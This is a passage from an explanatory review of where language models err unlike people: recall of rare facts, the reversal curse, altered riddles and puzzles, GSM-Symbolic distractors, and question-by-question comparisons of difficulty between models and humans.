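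If GPT-4o had not known how the cipher worked, its programs would have been wrong too, so the problem seems to lie elsewhere. Musawi and Lu suggest that it may have memorised the code, which is possible because programs for this cipher are common on the web. But even a memorised program can decode the text, because the same few lines work for any shift.

Running code may be even more useful on long problems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested twelve models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks that require tracking a sequence of changes. The paper argues that extended reasoning eventually fails on such tasks and that models then need to hand the work to a tool. A limit on how much the models could write may have caused part of the decline on the longest problems, which would exaggerate the advantage of using a tool.

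Using a program does not remove every source of error, because the model still has to write it. GPT-4 wrote correct programs much less often when an invented language numbered items from 1 instead of 0. Writing the program is not a problem for a common task like a shift cipher, but for an unfamiliar rule the effect of task probability could reappear in the code.

The model may also have to copy the data into the program. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of measurements from simulated physics experiments and asking them to rewrite it as a Python list. Even the leading models made mistakes on a substantial share of the lists, and such mistakes lead to wrong results even when the program itself is correct. A system can avoid this by passing the original file straight to the program.

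## Recalling facts about little-known people and in reverse order

Unlike decoding and sorting, finding a person's birthday from their name can't be done by following a rule. A model that cannot search the web must have learned the date, so input probability should matter more for this task.

McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking their five models for the birthdays of public figures, sorted into four groups of 100 by how often C4 mentions their names. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned group and 23% of the least-mentioned, while GPT-3.5 scored 99% and 9%. The effect was large and highly significant in all five models. All of these birthdays are on Wikipedia, so a system that looked them up could have scored 100% in every group.

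Some wrong answers are partly right. Jacques Hanegraaf, a Dutch cyclist, was born on December 14, 1960, but GPT-4 gave his birth date as November 16, 1960. It may have learned the year but not the month and day, or guessed the year from other facts about him.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats birthdays as a typical case of arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If many birthdays in a collection of text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The paper takes this idea from an estimator by Alan Turing and uses the share of facts seen only once to derive bounds on a model's errors.

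### Counting the relevant documents

A web page can mention a person without giving their birthday, so the number of times a name appears in training text only roughly measures how often a model has seen that person's birthday. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. Most of the models they used had public training text, so they could count documents in the text those models had learned from.

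The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant training documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The model had therefore seen many of these facts less often than the counts suggest. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

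Questions about obscure subjects could also be harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had many relevant documents, but about as accurate on questions that had few. It trained on about 30% less text and was slightly worse overall, which may explain some of the drop. But the experiment is much better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation alone.

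People who answered a similar set of questions did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. However, they had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, so this tested reading rather than memory. The result suggests that the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, but it doesn't show that people recall rare facts as easily as common ones.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

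Larger models recall rare facts more often. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on their recall of scholarly references. Across 16 of the models, from four families, model size and how often the topic appeared in training text together explained 60% of the variation in recall. Within individual families, they explained 74% to 94%.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer results suggest that the largest models have already stored many such facts but cannot always produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall,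 they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but they could not recall about a quarter to a third without thinking first. The difference between common and rare facts was mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

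A model had to pass only one of the storage tests but all four recall questions, so some difference between storage and recall was to be expected. The passage could also have helped a model infer a fact it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. Neither problem easily explains why recall was so much worse for rare facts.

Letting Gemini 3 Pro think before it answered raised its recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for common ones. These questions need no chain of reasoning, so the extra text probably helps the model retrieve stored facts. Reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had apparently not stored.

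### Learning that A is B

A model may also learn a fact in one direction but be unable to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They tested this on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which could not have appeared in earlier training.

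The researchers further trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They also included 30 facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. They then asked new questions about the facts that the model had seen in only one order:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
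|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The scores in the reverse direction are no better than guessing.

A model could have learned a little about the reverse direction without ever getting an answer right. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name after its description with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely on average. Using more facts, more wordings or a different model did not help.

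These experiments taught the facts in a short extra phase of training. Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies that make this phase a less likely cause of the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on artificial data, and those models also failed to reverse the facts. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influence a model's output, and found that documents with the two parts in the right order had far more influence than documents with them reversed.

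In the second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

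This experiment is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. The parent's name is also usually much rarer than the celebrity's, so reversing the question also makes the input less probable. GPT-4 might have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry. Based on output probability, we would expect the opposite result, since "Tom Cruise" is a far more common answer than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

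### Why only one direction improves

When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, it predicts "director" and then the film's title after seeing her name, so these words become more likely after her name. But the model predicts "Daphne Barrington" before it reaches the title, so the sentence doesn't train it to produce her name from the title.

In principle, learning one direction should help with the other, because Bayes' rule connects them:

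P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

If only one name leads to a description, that name should be nearly certain once the description is known. Training does not apply this rule. It improves the prediction of the description after the name, but the parameters it changes need not affect the prediction of the name after the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of this by Zhu and colleagues for a simplified one-layer model. Training on text in which B follows A strengthened the link from A to B until B was almost certain after A, but the probability of A after B never rose above chance.

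Reversing a fact stated in the prompt is different because the model does not have to retrieve it from its parameters. The name and the description both come before the answer, so the model can find the description and copy the name next to it. Documents often state a fact twice in different orders, so models get plenty of practice at this. When Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompt, after a few worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed them almost perfectly.

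Very small models may still have trouble recalling facts in reverse order. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested models on statements such as "The son of Michael is John" and compared the probabilities of the right name and a distractor. It reports that the distractor tended to get the higher probability when the question reversed the relation, though this tendency appears much weaker in Mistral, a larger model.

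### Training in both directions

One remedy is to train on reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" would become "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". The reversed sentence is wrong as English, but training on it makes the model predict her name from the title. This method did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same total computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because many facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

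Another remedy is to train models to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained partly this way, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A related training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such training actually teaches. They compared BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, with a left-to-right model that they trained to restore sentences with missing words. In a control condition, they never removed the name, so neither model had to predict it from the rest of the sentence. On reverse questions, the scores were:

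| Type of fact | Filling in blanks | Left to right, restoring sentences | Either method, name never removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The model therefore has to practise predicting the name from the description, because seeing words on both sides is not enough. The table does not show which method is better, because the models in the last two rows also differed in size and earlier training.

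Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for each fact and its reverse. Each pair of states was no closer than might be expected for separate facts, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. This suggests that a model stores the two directions separately, though these methods would miss a more complicated connection.

Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order instead of working from left to right. Filling the blank in "[blank] is B" teaches such a model to predict A when B comes after the blank, but in the reverse question B comes before it. They explain why the training still helps by splitting B's contribution into two factors:

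Support for A = attention paid to B × strength of the link from B to A

In many models, a word's position affects the first factor but not the second. Jeon and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model, training on the original sentence strengthens the link, which the model can then use when B comes first. To answer the reverse question, the model must also attend enough to B. Their proof about attention relies on assumptions that nobody has established for practical models, but tests on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, gave results consistent with the explanation.

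This is consistent with the finding that models store the two directions separately. The shared link always runs from B to A, whatever the word order; predicting B from A needs another link. In both accounts, a model can answer with A only if its training included predicting A from B.

### Reverse questions in newer models

The difference is much smaller for real facts in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without thinking, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. With thinking, the difference fell from 9 points to 2. GPT-5 may have read many of the facts in both orders, so this doesn't mean that models trained left to right can now learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other.

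The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but recall it less reliably in one.

A simpler explanation, however, is that a multiple-choice question supplies the possible names, so a model can check each one in the direction it has learned. If the options include Daphne Barrington, a model that can recall what she directed only when given her name can still pick her out. Thinking might help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidates and check them. The multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the reverse direction.

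A search tool can help with both rare facts and reverse questions by putting a relevant document into the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents the training text contained. Some dependence remained, because the search systems did slightly worse on rarer facts.

### How people recall facts

People also know more about famous people than obscure ones, and nobody can recall a birthday they have never come across, so the effect of frequency on the birthday task is not in itself a non-human error pattern. Models may differ from people in which facts they encounter often, since a model's exposure to a fact depends on how often people write about it. A person may know their neighbour's birthday even though no web page mentions it.

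Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failure to recall a fact it has stored to having a word on the tip of your tongue. People often recover such a word by thinking about related things, and they may recognise an answer they couldn't produce. The researchers describe a similarity in behaviour and don't claim that models and people use the same process.

Direction affects people's recall too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found backward recall harder. In one of these, by Li and Lewandowsky, changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people may use different processes for the two. But remembering a sequence in reverse differs from answering a question about a single fact, because a person has to keep track of many items to recite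 the alphabet backwards and only two to connect a director with a film.

The non-human part of the pattern is most likely the almost complete failure to reverse a newly learned fact. GPT-3 could produce a name from its description 96.7% of the time but could hardly ever produce a description from its name. A person who had learned the name that well might struggle to recall the exact description, but would probably remember something about it. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in people as stark as this one. The most direct way to measure the difference would be to teach people the same invented facts, which they did not do.

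## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A model can also fail because it has learned the usual answer to a puzzle too well. If someone changes a well-known puzzle so that this answer is wrong, a model will often give it anyway.

In one popular riddle, you are trapped in a room with three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safest, because the lion must have starved. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the puzzle so that the first door leads to "a room of nothing" and the lion last ate three days ago. The first door is now obviously safest, and a model that still picks the third is wrong because the lion would be alive and hungry.

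Multiplying a likelihood by a prior can produce this mistake. Suppose that in text about this riddle, "the third door" is 50 times as common an answer as "the first door". The new wording should reduce the third door's likelihood to zero. But most of the words are the same as before, so a model might assign the third door a likelihood of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for the first. Multiplying by prior weights of 50 and 1 gives 2.5 for the third door and 0.9 for the first, so the model picks the third door, where the lion is.

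The prior in this example depends on the question, whereas output probability ignores it. "The third door" is more common than "the first door" after a riddle about a fire, an assassin and a lion, but not much more common in general text. The wording of the question therefore also affects the answer, as it did when GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision" because the instructions mentioned ciphers.

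Task probability may also contribute. Most questions that sound like riddles have a trick, so a model may answer as if there is one even if it hasn't memorized the particular riddle.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the Internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the day after Sunday.

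They gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They report that no model used an extended reasoning mode. They also gave 100 adults six riddles each, three of them altered, with no time limit.

The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The altered riddles were therefore easier for people, which rules out general difficulty as the reason the models did worse on them.

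To find out how well the models remembered the originals, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The last column shows how many they reproduced almost exactly:

| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
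| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for originals and by 0.76 for altered riddles. If a model had a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, that increase would lower it to about 43%.

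This is good evidence that training text contributes to the error, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a riddle it has never seen. But the effect is modest, and a model that remembers the original riddle doesn't always make the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones, for reasons the study does not establish.

When models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of their answers relied on a trick or an unusual interpretation. Some of these may have repeated the original riddle's answer and others may have used a new trick, and these errors have different causes. Studies of logic puzzles give more direct evidence that models recall the original answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 well-known puzzles and on versions with the difficulty removed. All of the models did much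 better on the originals, and some of their wrong solutions to the easy versions were nearly identical to the original solutions.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors when they tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions.

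### Practised solutions in people

People also persist with solutions that have worked before. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or mental set. Luchins first demonstrated it in 1942 with 11 problems about measuring water with three jars, according to *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023).

Suppose three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and you need to measure out 100. You can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. The same method works if the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and you need 20, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. A shorter method also works, since 23 − 3 = 20, but people who have just practised the long one tend to overlook it.

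Here the long method still gives the right answer, whereas the usual answer to an altered riddle is wrong. A closer comparison is a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method gives 42, so only 28 − 3 works. A person who tries the long method can see that 42 is wrong. A model that picks the wrong door gets no such clear sign of its mistake, though rereading the question could reveal it.

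The riddle study is weak evidence that people don't make this kind of error, because its participants had little chance to make it. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models could recite many of the riddles. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the lion has no memorized answer to give by mistake. A fairer test would have people memorize the original riddles and later answer altered versions mixed in with other questions.

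*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models for the effect by including worked examples in the request. The examples improved accuracy but did not change how many steps the models took, whereas practice on water-jar problems leads people to use more steps than they need. The paper nevertheless concludes that the models have a mental set, because they needed several steps to be accurate on problems that people can solve in one. This is weak evidence, since models often need written steps for other reasons.

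So the studies do not establish that the error differs in kind from the Einstellung effect, though its trigger does seem to differ. In the water-jar experiments, the trigger is practice a few minutes earlier. For a model, it is wording that resembles text from training, which can include far more puzzles than anyone remembers. This could make the error more common in models, and harder to anticipate for a user who doesn't recognise the original puzzle.

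The error may also matter outside puzzles. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* attributes some failures on medical problems to similarly inflexible reasoning.

### Irrelevant details in school maths

A model's usual answer is clearly wrong only if the altered question is clear. This was a problem for a well-known series of school maths tests. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems, into templates so that the names and numbers could be changed. One version, NoOp (short for "no operation"), also added a detail that was supposed to make no difference to the answer.

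GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, fell from 94.9% to 63.0% accuracy when the problems included such details, and other models fell further. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

One added detail was that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree were unusually small. A pupil might reasonably wonder whether to leave those four out, because there is no other obvious reason to mention them. A model that subtracts them may therefore have misjudged what the questioner wanted rather than failed to reason.

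*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so the replication needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra detail for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each detail was irrelevant and approved only 117.

One approved detail was a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". That would change the player's score, so a model that took it into account would arguably be right.

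The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all 945 problems, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. With the 117 approved problems, it fell by at most 2 percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. This was true even of the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so the smaller drops came from removing ambiguous problems rather than from using newer models.

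With only 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of several points, but not one of 30. A more serious concern is that a language model, GPT-5.5, chose which problems to keep. If models tend to find the same details confusing, it may have removed the problems that other models would get wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the details and approved 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the result more convincing, but the two models often disagreed about individual details. It would be better to use human judges and to have people solve the same problems.

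The original result is therefore poor evidence of a non-human error pattern. If people also subtracted the small apricots, the models would have interpreted the question as people do. A preference for using every number could still come from training text, because school problems rarely include numbers the solver doesn't need. But pupils learn from the same kinds of problems and may pick up the same habit.

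Ambiguity could affect altered riddles too, since "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. While grading, Fascendini and colleagues found that some riddles had more than one valid solution, so they also accepted reasonable alternatives, such as that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and he left on a Monday. The models still did much worse on the altered riddles. People usually gave the plain answer to the same questions, so the wording alone does not explain the models' errors.

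### One family puzzle with different numbers

Another way to avoid ambiguity is to keep the puzzle the same and change only its numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), using a puzzle they call Alice in Wonderland. The solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's number of sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

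The main experiment used four versions:

| Alice's siblings, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers tested dozens of models, at least 30 times for each combination of version and instructions. One set of instructions simply asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and a third allowed only the final answer.

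Most models did badly on every version, and some never gave a correct answer. Averaged over the four versions and the instructions that allowed written steps, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was nearly always right on the version with 4 brothers and 1 sister but nearly always wrong on the one with 4 sisters and 1 brother, whichever instructions it received.

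On the versions that models often got wrong, the most common wrong answer was Alice's own number of sisters. People could easily make this mistake too by forgetting to count Alice. But a model would make it almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another, which looks non-human. Nezhurina and colleagues infer from the structure of the puzzle, not from tests on people, that a person who understood why the answer is 2 in one version should have no trouble finding 5 in another.

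The four versions differ in word order as well as in their numbers. Two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first, which may explain part of the difference.

The sampling method may also have made the differences look larger. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable token. If the answer depends on a choice between two tokens, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 60% will choose it about 98% of the time at this temperature, while a model that gives it 40% will choose it about 2% of the time. A small change in the model's probabilities could therefore turn near-perfect accuracy into near-total failure. Nezhurina and colleagues report that the main pattern also appeared with other settings, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

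The researchers also asked simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls it has in total. The question about girls has the same answers as the original puzzle, and the models did well on it with every set of numbers. They could evidently read the numbers, add one and recognise that Alice is a girl.

This control also counts against a simple explanation based on output probability. If GPT-4 gave 5 less often because 5 is a less common answer than 2, it should have done so in both questions. The training text may have affected the answers in another way, such as by including many similar puzzles with particular numbers, but Nezhurina and colleagues did not count such puzzles. The swings do not match what people find difficult, but they do not show that training frequency was the cause.

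Reasoning models did better on average, but their scores also varied between versions of the puzzle. In one variant about friends instead of siblings, everyone is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of these and o1-mini 53%, although both scored at least 90% on MATH-500, a set of much harder maths problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied much less. But on a longer puzzle about circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% with one number in it and above 80% with another. All of these models predate 2026, so the results may not apply to current ones.

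Newer models are also harder to test because the puzzle has become familiar. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly all of the original versions. But it did badly on a similar puzzle about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data.

To test whether this was plausible, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the puzzle about Alice and Bob. This shows that training on the puzzle can produce such a pattern, but it doesn't show that this happened with Claude.

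## Whether people and models find the same items hard

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no people. They found that GPT-4 decodes likely sentences better than unlikely ones, but a person working in a hurry might show the same difference. The studies of altered alphabets and altered riddles did include people, but they mostly compared average scores on two versions of a task. A closer comparison goes question by question, to see whether people and models get the same ones wrong.

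McCoy and colleagues propose first studying a model on its own terms, by asking what its training should make easy or hard, and then comparing the results with human behaviour. The order matters because a test designed around human abilities can miss a model's weaknesses. For example, researchers would be unlikely to compare ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 without considering what web pages contain. The comparison with people is also necessary because they too are sensitive to how common words are, so they could share a weakness that follows from a model's training.

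### Comparing scores question by question

Two solvers can have the same average score but fail on different questions. In this invented example, people and a model both average 70%:

| Question | People correct | Model correct | Rank for people | Rank for model | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 80% | 90% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
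| D | 60% | 70% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

We can compare the two rankings with the Spearman correlation, as in the counting experiments. When there are no ties, the formula for n questions is:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. It would be −1 if one ranking were the reverse of the other.

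Questions B to E have the same order of difficulty for people and the model, so question A alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.4. Many small disagreements could give the same figure, which is why individual questions are worth checking as well as the overall correlation. With only five questions, about a quarter of random orderings would reach 0.4 or more.

### Easy words that models miss

Some striking mismatches come from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a game in which players get seven letters and try to find as many words of four or more letters as they can. They can repeat letters, but every word must include the central one. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave models 58 of these puzzles and compared the results with the success rates of 10,000 people per puzzle. They tested five Qwen3 models,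 Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, in 39 combinations of model and settings.

Words that people often missed were also somewhat harder for the models. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.42, with the highest values for Claude and GPT-5-mini. But the models nearly always missed some words that most people found:

| Word | People who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
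| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

These miss rates are less surprising than they look. Thirty of the 39 combinations used Qwen3 models, and the best of those found only 23% of all the words. Across all 39 combinations, the average miss rate for four-letter words was over 70%. Tuck and Verma also picked these examples from about 2,000 different words because the mismatch was large.

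Even so, the stronger models must have missed "data" often. It was an answer in five puzzles, so there were 195 attempts to find it, and the published percentage implies that 12 succeeded. Claude and GPT-5-mini made 45 of the attempts, so even if all 12 successes were theirs, they missed the word 33 times. At their best settings, Claude found 57% of all words and GPT-5-mini found 68%.

"Data" is a common word, so output probability alone would predict that models find it easily. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that its unusual pattern of letters makes it seem implausible to a model, but they did not measure how often the words or letter patterns occur in training text.

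Many of the missed words contain repeated letters, which suggests another possible cause. The researchers ran the Qwen3 models with a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. This could discourage a model from writing "papa", or from listing a word it had already written in its chain of thought. But Claude and GPT-5-mini ran with their default settings, so the penalty probably doesn't explain their misses.

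Word length affected models much more than people. People's success rate was 1.3 times as high for four-letter words as for words of seven letters or more. For the models, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to over 71. Splitting long words into more tokens doesn't seem to be the cause, since the number of tokens had no detectable effect among the Qwen3 models when the researchers controlled for the number of letters. However, people could use hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words, which may have helped them with the long ones.

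Cases in which people succeed and models fail are far rarer among exam questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Of the third of questions that real students found easiest, at most 1.3% in any exam were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. One reason for the difference may be that most exam questions offer a choice of answers, whereas a Spelling Bee player has to think of each word.

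### Hard questions that models solve

In the exam study, most of the mismatch came from questions that were hard for students but easy for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. On the other three exams, that share was between 22% and 32%.

To compare the models' own errors with the students' difficulties, Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class taking the exam. They used the Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question:

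P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance approaches 100%.

Question difficulty estimated from the models' errors correlated with difficulty for students at 0.13 for medicine, 0.39 for SAT maths and about 0.3 for the other two exams. The medical result is partly a ceiling effect. For about three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, so a few errors, often by the weakest models, determined how those questions ranked. We can't tell from this result how well the rankings would agree on questions that are difficult for the models.

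Dutch word puzzles leave more room for mistakes. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave models three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, "advocaat" is the name of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. The test had 200 puzzles, and three people answered each one. This table shows the accuracy of several models according to how many of the three people were right:

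| Model | None right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

The models did better on puzzles that more people solved, although the pattern was less regular for some of the smaller models. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, so it is clearly better at these puzzles than the people were. But it still failed more often on the puzzles that people found harder. Its failure rate was 27.5% on the puzzles that nobody solved, nearly six times the 4.7% on those that everyone solved.

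Some of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed may not be especially hard. People were right 54% of the time overall, so even if all 200 puzzles were equally difficult, all three people would miss about 20 of them by chance. The actual number is more than twice as high, which shows that the puzzles differ in difficulty, but three answers per puzzle are too few to identify the hard ones reliably.

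### Errors and estimates of difficulty

A model's errors are different from its estimates of what people will find hard, and Li and colleagues measured both. To get the estimates, they gave each model a question with its correct answer and asked how difficult the question was.

The models' difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with how hard students found the questions. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models tended to underestimate difficulty and to give similar estimates for very different questions. The more capable models' estimates matched each other more closely than they matched the student data, which Li and colleagues call a "machine consensus".

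The models' difficulty ratings agree with each other, but the models don't necessarily fail on the same questions. A model's ratings were only weakly related to its own errors. When the researchers compared a question that a model got wrong with one that it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time on average, while random ratings would give 50%. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%.

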